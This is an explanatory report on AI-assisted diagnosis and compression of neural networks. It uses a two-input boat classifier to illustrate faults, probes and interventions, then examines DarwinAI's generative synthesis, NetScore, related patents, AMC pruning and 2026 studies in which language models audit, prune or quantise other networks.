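# Generative synthesis and network diagnostics: using AI to analyse, compress and debug neural networks

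## What does it mean to diagnose a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many small calculations. Its designers choose how the calculations connect, but the numbers used in them, billions in a large network, come from training on examples. So when a network gives wrong answers, its designers have no line of code to correct. Diagnosing a network means detecting that it goes wrong, finding out where and why, and ideally fixing it.

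People increasingly hand this work to other learned systems. In 2018 the company DarwinAI did this with generative synthesis, a method in which one learned part produces compact networks and another probes them. Researchers have since used language models to label the parts of networks, and in November 2026 some reported "weight-space programming", in which a general language model reads or edits a network's raw numbers without further training. In this report, the *examined network* is the one being inspected, compressed or repaired, and the *examiner* is the learned system that does this work.

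### Units, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the unit. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Without the simple function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

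After training, the weights and constants stay the same from one input to the next. (Counts of a network's weights normally include the constants.) *Activations* are the values that the units take while the network processes a particular input, so they change with every photograph or sentence. A *forward pass* is one run of an input through the network to its output.

Most training follows a gradient. The network starts with random weights and processes an example, and a formula, the loss, turns the gap between its output and the right answer into one number L. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the rate at which L would change if w changed slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

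w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. *Fine-tuning* repeats this procedure on a trained network, using a smaller, more specific set of examples. The procedure depends only on the loss on the training examples, not on how the network reaches its answers, and many faults result from this.

Two kinds of network come up often in this field. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment. It produces whole replies by adding one fragment at a time. A game-playing policy network takes in the state of a game and outputs a score for each possible move.

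### A network with two inputs

A single unit with two inputs can show what diagnosis involves. Suppose a network consisting of this unit is used to detect whether a picture contains a boat. The input x1 is 1 if the boat is there and 0 if not. The input x2 is 1 if the picture shows water, the boat's usual background, and 0 if not. The network computes x1 + 2·x2 − 1 and answers yes if the result is above zero. The table gives its answers and those of two edited versions discussed below.

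| Object x1 | Background x2 | Right answer | Original: x1 + 2·x2 − 1 | Background weight 0: x1 − 1 | Constant −0.5 as well: x1 − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | −1, no | −1, no | −0.5, no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0, no (wrong) | 0, no (wrong) | 0.5, yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | 1, yes (wrong) | −1, no | −0.5, no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 2, yes | 0, no (wrong) | 0.5, yes |

The original network makes two *errors*, or wrong outputs. It outputs yes for water without a boat and no for a boat without water. The *fault* is the property of the network that produces these errors, here a combination of weights and constant that makes the output depend on the background. Training could easily have left this fault in place, because if every training picture showed either a boat on water or neither, the network would have classified them all correctly and the loss would not have led to any change. The background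 is then a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

### What the examiner has access to

An examiner with access to *inputs and outputs* can query the network and record its responses. Access to *activations* adds the values inside the network during each forward pass. Researchers often study these with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. An examiner with the *weights* has the network itself and, if able to run it, can also obtain the activations and outputs.

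The literature on audits uses coarser terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations. White-box access covers all internals, including gradients, and the right to fine-tune the system.

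Four queries reveal both of the boat network's errors but do not determine its weights, because 0.4·x1 + 3·x2 − 1 gives the same four answers. The unit's value before the yes-or-no cutoff is more informative. It is exactly 0 for the boat alone, so the network only just misses that case. The weights give the whole computation, but the numbers 1, 2 and −1 do not show that x2 stands for water, or that water should not count. An examiner has to get that from a description of the task.

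In a larger network, swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, write this invariance as f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x), meaning that for every input x, the network f gives the same output with the rearranged weights ρ(θ) as with the original weights θ. Two weight files can therefore look very different and still represent the same function.

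Researchers disagree about how much auditors gain from access to a model's internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this access lets auditors mount stronger attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly. In one later example, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that interventions on the internals of language models often indicated substantial bias where tests on inputs and outputs showed little.

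Liu and Yang (2026) found the opposite in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated stroke patients, planted a known relationship in most of them, and gave them to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. Astra had a calculator that held either a network's weights or only its predictions. It recovered the relationship in all 39 runs that had one, and did as well with predictions alone as with weights. But these networks had at most 38,401 weights and 20 inputs, and they responded smoothly, so a program can query them enough to cover their behaviour. Nobody can do that for all the texts that a language model might receive. The two findings are probably compatible, and results from small networks do not establish what an auditor of a large one needs.

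### Detecting, locating, explaining, repairing

An examiner can detect, locate, explain or repair a fault. It *detects* a fault by showing that the network makes errors on some kind of input. It *locates* the fault by identifying the part responsible, whether an input, a unit, a layer or a weight. It *explains* the fault by identifying the mechanism, which is the internal computation that causes the output. The examiner demonstrates the mechanism by changing that computation and seeing the output change as predicted. It *repairs* the fault by changing the network so that the errors stop and the correct answers remain.

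Detecting an error does not show where in the network it comes from. The boat network outputs yes for water alone. A network that computes x1 + 0.5 would make the same error, but the source would be different, because that network ignores the background and outputs yes for every input.

*Attribution*, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to an output, goes a step further. In a single unit, the natural score is the input times its weight. For water alone, this gives 0 to the object and 2 to the background, which correctly points to x2. For the boat alone, it gives 1 to the object and 0 to the background. These scores are accurate but of little help, because the object pushed the output in the right direction and the constant −1 cancelled it. The constant is not an input, so it gets no score, and attribution misses that half of the fault.

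Suppose an engineer acts on it and sets the background's weight to 0. This removes the false yes, but x1 − 1 never rises above zero, so the network now also misses the boat on its usual background, a case it used to get right. It still makes two errors. The network answers all four cases correctly only when the engineer also changes the constant to −0.5.

Knowing the mechanism would have prevented some of the damage. The background adds 2 and the constant subtracts 1, which leaves a score above zero, so any background weight of 1 or less removes the false yes. With a weight of exactly 1, the boat on water still scores 1 and passes. The network still misses the boat without water, and fixing that requires a change elsewhere.

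A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was right. The network 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 also gets all four cases right, although its background weight is still the original 2. Someone who found it by trial and error could report complete success without noticing the background. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), a comparison of tools from software engineering and machine learning, evaluates locating and repairing faults as separate tasks and includes random search as a baseline for repair. It also treats a badly chosen loss function as something to fix. By that standard, the boat network's problem starts outside the network, in its training pictures.

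These gaps are just as visible in networks that do more. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models trained on data from a real stroke trial, and had Astra audit each model three times using only queries. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Across all the audits, which included clean models, it also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in a model's output, but 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing in the model. A list like this would probably include the true fault, but an engineer would have no quick way to tell which entry it was.

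Astra was weakest at repairing the simulated networks. In one of them, the training records had understated deaths among women farmers over 65. Liu and Yang report that Astra, using the calculator, identified this subgroup in all six runs. They then named the subgroup and asked Astra to edit the network to raise the predicted risk there by 1.6 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of death) without changing predictions for anyone else. Astra raised it by 1.48 to 1.49, but also changed the other patients' predictions by about 0.2 on average. A script that ran in 0.2 seconds did slightly better on both measures.

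Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a wider gap in language models that had to pick out urgent cases from descriptions of patients. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of 144 dangerous cases. Given one dangerous and one harmless case, a probe on the model's activations ranked the dangerous one higher about 98% of the time. The team then tried to correct the misses by pushing the activations in the direction that separated caught cases from missed ones. At the strongest setting, the model caught 19 of the 79 cases it had missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had caught. Another method, on another model, corrected 17 of 85 misses but undid 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than changing concepts at random. The probe was trained on physicians' labels and the language model had no such help, so the 98% figure shows what a trained probe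 can extract from the activations, not what the model could use.

### When a correlation becomes a cause

In the boat network's training pictures, boats and water always appear together. The network's output therefore correlates perfectly with both, and observing it on such pictures can't show which one matters. An intervention, which changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, can. Removing the boat from a picture of a boat on water lowers the output from 2 to 1, which still means yes, while removing the water instead lowers it to 0, which means no.

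*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims about networks by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its example is a language model that refuses requests. A claim on the lowest rung is that certain activations correlate with refusals. A claim on the middle rung is that replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A claim on the top rung is that the model would have refused on a particular forward pass if the activations had been different. According to the paper, researchers often describe evidence from the lowest rung in the language of the upper two.

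Probes are a common diagnostic tool, but their results are easy to over-interpret. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, an accurate probe may have picked up a feature that merely accompanies the property being tested, and a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise. Even if the information is there, later layers may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, yet swapping in activations from another image there had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, though probes recovered little information about the count.

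Interventions can also mislead, because one that changes too little may fail even if the model uses the information being tested. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) examined how language models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activations at any single position in the text transferred the task 0% of the time. The task did transfer when the activations at nearly all positions were replaced together.

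Some researchers think a diagnosis does not always need to identify a cause. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) defends correlational analysis for predicting how a model will respond to new inputs, and points out that other sciences rely on it. The boat network partly supports this view. The rule "it says yes whenever there is water" predicts all four answers, which is enough for a user who only wants to know when to distrust the network. But the rule does not show that setting the background's weight to 0 will make the network miss every boat. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an explanation by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible. By that standard, the rule is good enough for warning users but lacks the detail needed to repair the network.

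### Making a network smaller

Compression works on the same numbers that diagnosis examines, but its purpose is to save memory, time or energy. *Pruning* removes weights or whole units, preferably those whose removal does the least harm. *Quantisation* stores the numbers with fewer digits. *Distillation* trains a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

Pruning, quantisation and distillation can each alter or preserve a fault without anyone intending it. Setting the background's weight to 0 was a small case of pruning, and it replaced one error with another. If an engineer quantised the repaired boat network to whole numbers and the constant −0.5 became −1, the network would again miss every boat. A small network distilled to match the original boat network perfectly would repeat both of its errors.

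## How does generative synthesis work?

Pruning, quantisation and distillation each shrink one network at a time. *FermiNets* (Wong, Shafiee and colleagues, 2018) describes generative synthesis, which instead trains a *generator* to produce small networks. A second model, the *inquisitor*, probes these networks and uses their responses to update the generator's parameters.

### DarwinAI

All four authors worked at DarwinAI, a company in Waterloo, Ontario. Biometric Update names Sheldon Fernandez, Arif Virani and Alexander Wong, a professor at the University of Waterloo, among its founders. The University of Waterloo's *New technology makes artificial intelligence more private and portable* also names Mohammad Javad Shafiee as a founder. The founders had already described a forerunner called "evolutionary synthesis", which drew some notice at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016 and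 2017, according to The Next Platform's *Self-Creating Neural Networks That Explain Themselves*.

DarwinAI launched a commercial platform on 18 September 2018 (Vizard, 2018, *DarwinAI Applies AI to Make AI More Efficient*). Wong, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) presented the method again in *GenSynth*, a four-page article in the journal *Electronics Letters*. Hardware companies that worked with DarwinAI published large gains. Intel reported that two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and NASNet, ran up to 16.3 and 9.6 times faster on one of its processors. But those speedups came from both DarwinAI's networks and Intel's own software optimisations, so they don't show how much generative synthesis contributed.

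DarwinAI later specialised in visual inspection for manufacturers. It had raised over US$15 million by 2022, according to CDO Magazine. Apple bought the company in early 2024, Gurman (2024) reported in *Apple quietly purchased an AI startup this year*. Dozens of employees moved to Apple, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple buys Canadian start-up DarwinAI after falling behind Microsoft, Google*. RTTNews' *Apple Acquires Canadian Startup DarwinAI* reported that DarwinAI's website and social media accounts had gone offline.

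### The optimisation problem

Wong and colleagues treat a network as a graph, N = {V, E}, where V is the set of vertices (the units) and E is the set of edges (the connections between them). In the boat network, V would contain the two inputs and the output unit, and E would contain the two connections.

The generator is a function G(s; θ_G), where θ_G is the set of parameters it learns during training. Its input s is a *seed* from the set S of all possible seeds, and its output is a network N_s = G(s). Each seed gives its own network, so an engineer could in principle draw as many different networks as needed from a trained generator.

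Two more functions define what counts as a good network. The performance function U takes a network and returns a single number, with higher numbers for better networks. The indicator function 1_r returns 1 if a network meets the operational requirements r, such as an accuracy of at least 89%, and 0 if it does not. The problem is then:

G = max_G U(G(s)) subject to 1_r(G(s)) = 1, for all s ∈ S

The goal is to find, among the generators whose networks meet the requirements for every seed, the one whose networks score highest on U. The notation is a little loose, because the left side is a generator while the maximum of U is a number; "arg max" would be the usual way to write it. The formula also doesn't specify how to combine the scores from different seeds, so someone programming it would have to decide whether to maximise the average, for example, or the worst case.

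Under U, a network can make up for lower accuracy by being smaller, but it must still meet the requirement in 1_r. A network with an accuracy of 88.9% fails that requirement however small it is.

### One cycle of generator and inquisitor

There are far too many possible generators to try them all, so Wong and colleagues look for an approximate solution by repeating a cycle. The inquisitor is a function I(G; θ_I) with its own parameters θ_I. It takes in a generator and outputs Δθ_G, a set of changes to that generator's parameters. Both parts start from U, the requirements and a *prototype* φ, which is an existing network design such as ResNet. Cycle number k then goes as follows:

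1. The generator G_k receives a seed s_k and produces a network.
2. The system sends a set X of stimulus signals into selected units and connections of that network.
3. It records the set Y of responses.
4. It updates the inquisitor's parameters θ_I, using the responses, the network's score on U and whether the network met the requirements. This gives the inquisitor I_{k+1}.
5. The updated inquisitor outputs Δθ_G. Applying these changes gives the generator G_{k+1}, which starts the next cycle.

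The score and the requirement check show whether a network is good, but not which of its parts make it so. The responses are supposed to show this. Wong and colleagues write that the inquisitor uses them to derive "information-theoretic insights" about how efficient the network's architecture is. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another. As an illustration not taken from the paper, a unit that gives the same response to every stimulus reveals nothing about the input, so a network could probably do without it. Similarly, if two units always respond identically, one of them is redundant.

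So the inquisitor looks for waste rather than faults. A unit that responds to water in pictures of boats helps the network score well on the training pictures, so there is no efficiency reason to remove it. The group later adapted the inquisitor into a tool called GSInquire, which explains networks' decisions to people.

### Information density and NetScore

Any such search depends on how it scores a network. The simplest measure that Wong and colleagues report is *information density*, which is accuracy divided by the number of weights:

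D(N) = a(N) / p(N)

Here a(N) is the network's accuracy in percent and p(N) is its number of weights in millions. This measure does not include computing time. Some networks use each weight many times per image, so a network with few weights can still be slow.

Wong (2018), in *NetScore*, proposed a measure that also counts multiply-accumulate operations. One such operation multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. The boat network performs two per picture, and a large image network performs billions. The formula is:

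Ω(N) = 20 · log₁₀( a(N)^α / ( p(N)^β · m(N)^γ ) )

The new symbol m(N) is the number of operations in billions. The exponents α, β and γ set how much accuracy, size and computation count. Wong chose α = 2 and β = γ = 0.5 so that accuracy counts most. The logarithm, borrowed from the decibel scale, compresses a very wide range of values so that they are easier to compare.

For a made-up network with 70% accuracy, 4 million weights and 1 billion operations, the fraction is 70² / (√4 · √1) = 4,900 / 2 = 2,450, and the score is 20 · log₁₀(2,450), or about 67.8. Halving the number of weights without losing accuracy would add about 3 points.

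Wong computed the score for 60 networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Networks in the SqueezeNet family had some of the highest information densities because they have few weights, but their NetScores were much lower relative to other efficient networks because they need more operations. Wong calls the measure "by no means perfect" and suggests that future versions include other factors.

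Under this formula, cutting the number of weights to a tenth adds exactly 10 points to a network's NetScore, while a fall in accuracy from 61.8% to about 34.8% subtracts 10. A network could therefore become much less accurate and keep its NetScore if it also became small enough. In generative synthesis, only the accuracy requirement in 1_r prevents this.

NetScore can also rise when a fault only changes form. Setting the boat network's background weight to zero left its accuracy at 50%, but reduced its weights from three to two (counting the constant) and its operations from two to one. The network now misses every boat, yet its score rises by 10 · log₁₀(1.5 · 2), or about 4.8 points.

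### The three experiments

Wong and colleagues tested generative synthesis on three image tasks. They nicknamed the resulting networks FermiNets because of their small size. (A neural network used in quantum chemistry to model electrons is also called FermiNet, but it is unrelated.)

The first task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The prototype was ResNet, and the minimum required accuracy was 89%. Wong and colleagues compared four FermiNets with MobileNet, ShuffleNet and NASNet-L2C(S), three efficient networks by other designers.

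| Network | Accuracy, compared with NASNet-L2C(S) | Information density, compared with MobileNet | Operations, compared with NASNet-L2C(S) | NetScore, compared with MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FermiNet-A | about 1.4 points higher | over 12.5 times | over 2.7 times fewer | over 11.8 points higher |
| FermiNet-B | about 0.4 points higher | about 20 times | over 3.6 times fewer | over 15 points higher |
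| FermiNet-C | about 0.01 points higher | about 19 times | over 4.5 times fewer | over 15.6 points higher |
| FermiNet-D | not stated | over 26.4 times | about 5 times fewer | over 17.5 points higher |

Each network from A to D needs less computation than the one before, and accuracy also falls from A to C. The smallest differences in accuracy mean little, because 0.01 points is just one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varies between training runs. The savings in size and computation are too large for chance to explain. However, the comparison leaves out the ResNet prototype, so it doesn't show how much the method shrank that original design.

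The other two experiments do make that comparison. The second task was to label every pixel in CamVid, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, with an accuracy of at least 90%. The prototype, RefineNet, reached 90.3% and the generated FermiNet-SS reached 90.4%. FermiNet-SS had over 12 times the information density and needed about 2.6 times fewer operations. Its NetScore was about 15 points higher, which agrees with the formula because 10 · log₁₀(12 · 2.6) is 14.9 and the 0.1-point gain in accuracy adds almost nothing.

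The third task was to detect people in Parse27K, a set of pedestrian images, with a mean average precision of at least 61%. This measure is higher when a detector finds more of the objects in an image and raises fewer false alarms. The prototype, DetectNet, scored 61.8%. FermiNet-OD scored 61.0%, with over 10 times DetectNet's information density and over 11 times fewer operations. Those ratios imply a NetScore gain of at least 20.2 points. Wong and colleagues report a gain of more than 21, which is compatible because both ratios are lower bounds.

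FermiNet-OD ended up almost exactly at the minimum accuracy required, as one would expect if the search traded away accuracy until it reached the limit, though one network is weak evidence. Whoever sets the requirement decides how much accuracy the smaller network may lose. The requirement is an average over the test images, so it doesn't restrict which of them the smaller network gets wrong.

Wong and colleagues also ran both detectors on a Tegra X2, a mobile processor from Nvidia. FermiNet-OD processed over 4 times more images per joule. The energy saving was much smaller than the drop in operations, probably because a processor also uses energy to move data.

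A high NetScore is weaker evidence than these energy measurements. Wong and colleagues use NetScore to judge the results, but they also give it as an example of the function U that the generator learns to maximise. They don't say which U they used in the experiments. If it was NetScore, a high score shows only that the optimisation worked, and evidence that the networks are useful has to come from the other measures.

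### What the 2018 paper leaves out

Wong and colleagues don't describe generative synthesis in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it from their paper alone. They include a generator and an inquisitor in their equations but don't say whether these are neural networks or something else. They give no rule for updating θ_I from the responses or for computing Δθ_G. They also don't describe the stimulus signals, explain how the system chooses the units to probe, or say how many cycles it ran.

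The paper also doesn't explain how each new network gets its weights, which it needs before its accuracy can be measured. Training every new network from scratch would require a lot of computation in each cycle. Reusing weights from the prototype would require less, but it would also make the method more like ordinary pruning.

The claim about seeds is also hard to judge. The constraint requires every seed to produce an acceptable network, but the paper reports four networks for CIFAR-10 and one for each of the other tasks. It does not say whether the four came from one generator, or how often a seed produced a network that failed.

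For diagnosis, the most serious omission is that Wong and colleagues didn't test the inquisitor's "insights" separately. The experiments show that the whole system produced small, accurate networks, but not that probing contributed to this, since a search that used only the scores and the requirement check might have done as well. Wong and colleagues could have run the same cycle with the responses scrambled. If the networks had come out just as small, that would mean the inquisitor had learned nothing useful from the responses. They could also have used the inquisitor to predict which units a network can lose, then removed those units to check the prediction.

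### What the patents add

DarwinAI's patent applications are more concrete. In *System and Method for Automatic Building of Learning Machines Using Learning Machines*, Wong, Shafiee and Li (2019) describe two procedures that resemble the cycle of probing and rebuilding. The claims refer to analysers, tuners and builders, but not to a generator or an inquisitor, so we can only infer that the 2018 experiments used similar procedures.

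One procedure copies behaviour from a reference network to a target network, unit by unit. An engineer pairs units in the two networks, for example units 11 to 14 of a digit-reading network with units 1 to 4 of a new one. The system sends test signals through both and records o_ij, the output of unit i in response to signal j. It then picks the target's weights W so that paired units respond as similarly as possible:

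W = argmin_W ‖ O_reference − O_target(W) ‖_p

O stands for all the recorded outputs of a network, and ‖·‖_p is a standard measure of the distance between two lists of numbers. This method is distillation applied to units inside the network as well as to its final outputs, and it copies faults just as ordinary distillation does.

The other procedure decides which parts of a network to keep. The system runs data through the full network and records a score q_H, based on the network's output. It then removes a component, which can be a unit, a connection or a group of them, and records a new score q_B. The component's importance is:

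q = q_H / (q_H + q_B)

q is 0.5 if removing the component changes nothing, and 1 if removing it brings the output down to zero. A builder then keeps each component whose importance q is greater than 1 − f, where the factor f controls the size of the new network. In another version, the builder draws a random number for each component and keeps the component if q · f is larger than that number, so the same importance scores can lead to many different networks. The builder deletes anything left unconnected, the new network is trained, and the process can start again.

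These scores come from interventions, but they measure only how much a component affects the output, and a component can have a large effect for a bad reason. Suppose that all the test pictures for the boat network show a boat on water, for which the full network outputs 2. Without the background connection the output is 0, so the background's importance is 2 / (2 + 0) = 1. Without the object connection the output is 1, so the object's importance is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. With f = 0.3, the builder keeps only components that score above 0.7, so it keeps the background connection and drops the object connection.

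The new network computes 2·x2 − 1. It has one fewer connection, still classifies every training picture correctly, and makes the same two errors as the original. The importance scores were accurate, but following them removed the only part of the network that responded to boats.

*System and Method for Selecting Components in Designing Machine Learning Models*, a later application by Famouri, Shafiee and colleagues (2022), comes closer to diagnosis. Its analyser sends test signals through a network, ranks the components by efficiency and effectiveness, and replaces weak ones with better ones from a pool. Famouri and colleagues write that the ranking would help to identify issues in different parts of the network. The analyser can measure, among other things, how well a component separates the classes in the test data. On the boat network's training pictures, the object and the background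 would separate the classes equally well, so an engineer could not tell from this ranking which of the two the network should be using.

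## What does a compressed network gain and lose?

Engineers usually judge what a network loses through compression by one number, the drop in average accuracy. How informative that number is depends largely on the score that the compressor maximises.

### Generative synthesis after 2018

The 2018 paper on generative synthesis didn't specify which performance function U its generator maximised. In *AttoNets*, Wong, Lin and Chwyl (2019) used NetScore for U and required accuracy of at least 65% on ImageNet50, a test set derived from ImageNet. In that work, people fixed the overall layout, a chain of 16 modules with shortcut connections that carry data past a module unchanged, and generative synthesis designed the inside of each module.

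Most layers in these modules are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters over the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter's output is a channel. In the modules the generator produced, one layer reduces the data to a few channels, separate groups of filters process those channels, and two more layers mix the results and expand them again. The generator set the number of filters for each layer individually.

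The smallest of the four resulting networks, AttoNet-D, reached 66.3% accuracy with 0.32 million weights and 57.5 million operations per image. MobileNet-V1, which people designed for phones, reached 64.5% with about ten times as many weights and operations. AttoNet-A, the largest of the four, reached 73.0% with slightly fewer weights than MobileNet-V1 and about three quarters of the operations.

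AttoNet-D also beat MobileNet-V1 by 20.5 points on NetScore, though the generator was designed to maximise that score. Wong and colleagues compared the AttoNets only with networks that have a different overall layout, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the generator and how much from the human design. In a second test, they built an AttoNet into Mask R-CNN, a system that finds and outlines objects. This version needed about a fifth as many operations as one built on ResNet-50, but they don't report the ResNet-50 version's accuracy, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

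Shafiee, Nentwig and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Design for Accelerated Design of Compact Deep Neural Networks*, tried the method on a network from Audi Electronics Venture that detects cars, pedestrians and other objects on the road. One generated version had 55.2 million weights instead of 105.4 million, and needed 353 billion operations instead of 684 billion. Although it needed about half the operations, it ran less than twice as fast, with a speedup of 1.8 times on a V100, a data-centre processor from Nvidia, and 1.47 times on a small embedded processor. A chart in the paper shows that all ten generated networks had similar or higher accuracy than the original.

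Shafiee and colleagues also estimate that the tool cut an engineer's work from about 200 hours to 17. They calculated the larger figure by assuming that an engineer working by hand would run 46 experiments and spend four hours on each. The same assumptions give about 7,500 hours of processor time for the manual approach, yet the paper states 10,400.

### Learning how much to prune

Generative synthesis designs new architectures. In *AMC*, He, Lin and colleagues (2018) instead kept the existing architecture and trained an agent to decide how much to prune from each layer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward.

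For each layer, the agent receives 11 numbers, such as the layer's size, the number of operations it needs and how much pruning has already removed from earlier layers. The agent returns a pruning ratio, and a fixed rule removes that share of the layer, for example the smallest weights. After the last layer, the system measures the pruned network's accuracy without retraining it and uses the result to calculate the agent's reward.

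If the engineer sets a size budget, the reward is minus the error rate, and the system enforces the budget by limiting the agent's choices. Suppose a network has three layers of 100 weights each, the target is to remove 150 weights, and no layer may lose more than 80. If the agent removes nothing from the first layer, the last layer can lose at most 80, so the system makes the agent remove at least 70 from the middle one.

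Without a budget, the reward also counts the number of operations, written as FLOPs:

R = −Error · log(FLOPs)

AMC's reward formula penalises lost accuracy much more heavily than NetScore does. For a network with an error rate of 24% and 1 billion operations, halving the operations offsets a rise in error of only about 0.8 percentage points under AMC's reward, compared with about 12 under NetScore.

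He and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 to a fifth of its weights in four rounds, with fine-tuning after each. Accuracy on ImageNet went from 76.13% to 76.11%, while a human expert had shrunk the network only 3.4 times without loss. However, the removed weights are scattered through the layers, so the smaller network needs specialised hardware to run faster. To get a speedup on an ordinary phone, the team removed whole channels from MobileNet, which raised its speed from 8.1 to 16.0 images per second and lowered its accuracy from 70.6% to 70.2%.

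The agent learned to prune layers with 3×3 filters more heavily than layers with 1×1 filters. This shows which parts of the network are redundant, but not which parts cause its errors.

### DarwinAI's comparison of four methods

*State of Compact Architecture Search For Deep Neural Networks* (Shafiee, Hryniowski and colleagues, 2019) compared generative synthesis with group lasso, variational dropout and MorphNet. All five authors list DarwinAI as an affiliation. Group lasso and variational dropout train a network to push unneeded weights towards zero. MorphNet alternately shrinks and widens the network. Each of the four methods had to cut the network's operations to about a third. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

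| Network and test set | Original | Group lasso | Variational dropout | MorphNet | Generative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 67.8 | 61.6 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet at 64×64 pixels | 60.0 | 50.6 | 43.3 | 52.9 | 57.8 |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet at 64×64 pixels | 61.8 | 57.6 | 53.9 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

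Generative synthesis beat the other methods in every comparison, but it still lost 3.0 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It also compressed ResNet-50 much further, keeping 3.3 million of the original 25.6 million weights, while the other methods kept about 9 million.

The size of generative synthesis's lead is harder to trust. Shafiee and colleagues write that the rival methods depend heavily on well-chosen settings, but they don't describe how they chose them. They also changed variational dropout to make it remove whole filters, and they give one result per method, with no measure of how much results vary between runs. They credit generative synthesis with the smallest network on CIFAR-10, but their table lists 152,668 weights for generative synthesis and 151,238 for variational dropout.

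### The 16-fold speedup

The largest speedup claimed for generative synthesis is Intel's figure of 16.3 times for ResNet-50. This combines the effects of DarwinAI's smaller network and Intel's optimised version of TensorFlow, the software that runs the network. insideHPC's *DarwinAI Generative Synthesis Platform and Intel Optimizations for TensorFlow Accelerate Neural Networks* gives the figure as an improvement over "baseline measurements" but doesn't specify which software the baseline used. If the baseline used unoptimised TensorFlow, much of the speedup may come from Intel's software rather than from compression.

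To separate the two effects, Intel would have to run both the original and the smaller network on both versions of the software. If the optimised software alone made the original ResNet-50 eight times faster, for instance, the smaller network would account for only about a twofold speedup. The test with Audi's network, which isolates the effect of compressing the network, suggests that a speedup of around twofold is realistic, although it used a different network and different processors.

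### Language models as compressors

In 2026, several teams used general language models to make the compressor's decisions, without training them for the task. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash choose which layers of another language model to prune. Gemini receives a few scores for each layer, which combine the sizes of the layer's weights, activations and gradients, instead of the weights themselves. It returns a list of layers with the extra share to prune from each, between 1% and 15%. A program prunes them and measures perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. If perplexity rises by more than 15% in one step, the program restores the previous version and reports the failure to Gemini.

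This process removed 43% of all the weights in Qwen3-8B. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, fell from 77.4% to 56.7%. The best baseline fell to 36.3%, but it had to remove the four smallest of every eight weights, while Gemini's version could remove any weights and also took activations into account. Kodathala and Vunnam didn't test their pruning rule with the same share removed from every layer, so their results don't show whether Gemini's choices helped.

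Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Chips*, used a language-model agent to choose settings for fine-tuning quantised networks and running them on particular hardware. They report that inference in Llama models was up to 2.3 times faster than in unoptimised versions. On one phone, the agent correctly chose 8-bit numbers over 4-bit ones, which ran slower there. They also compared the agent with standard search algorithms on image networks. With 4-bit numbers, a ResNet-20 tuned by the agent reached 88.4% accuracy, against 82.9% for the best of those algorithms and 87.2% for human tuning. With 8-bit numbers on ResNet-50, the agent's lead over the algorithms shrank to less than 0.1 points, well within the reported variation.

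The most thorough test comes from *QDA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). To quantise a language model, the agent, Claude Opus 5.5, designs a "recipe", which is a sequence of methods with their settings and sample texts. The agent can combine 21 existing methods and write its own code. Measuring the accuracy of one candidate takes 23 to 86 hours of processor time, so the agent uses a faster score that compares the compressed model's predictions with the original's.

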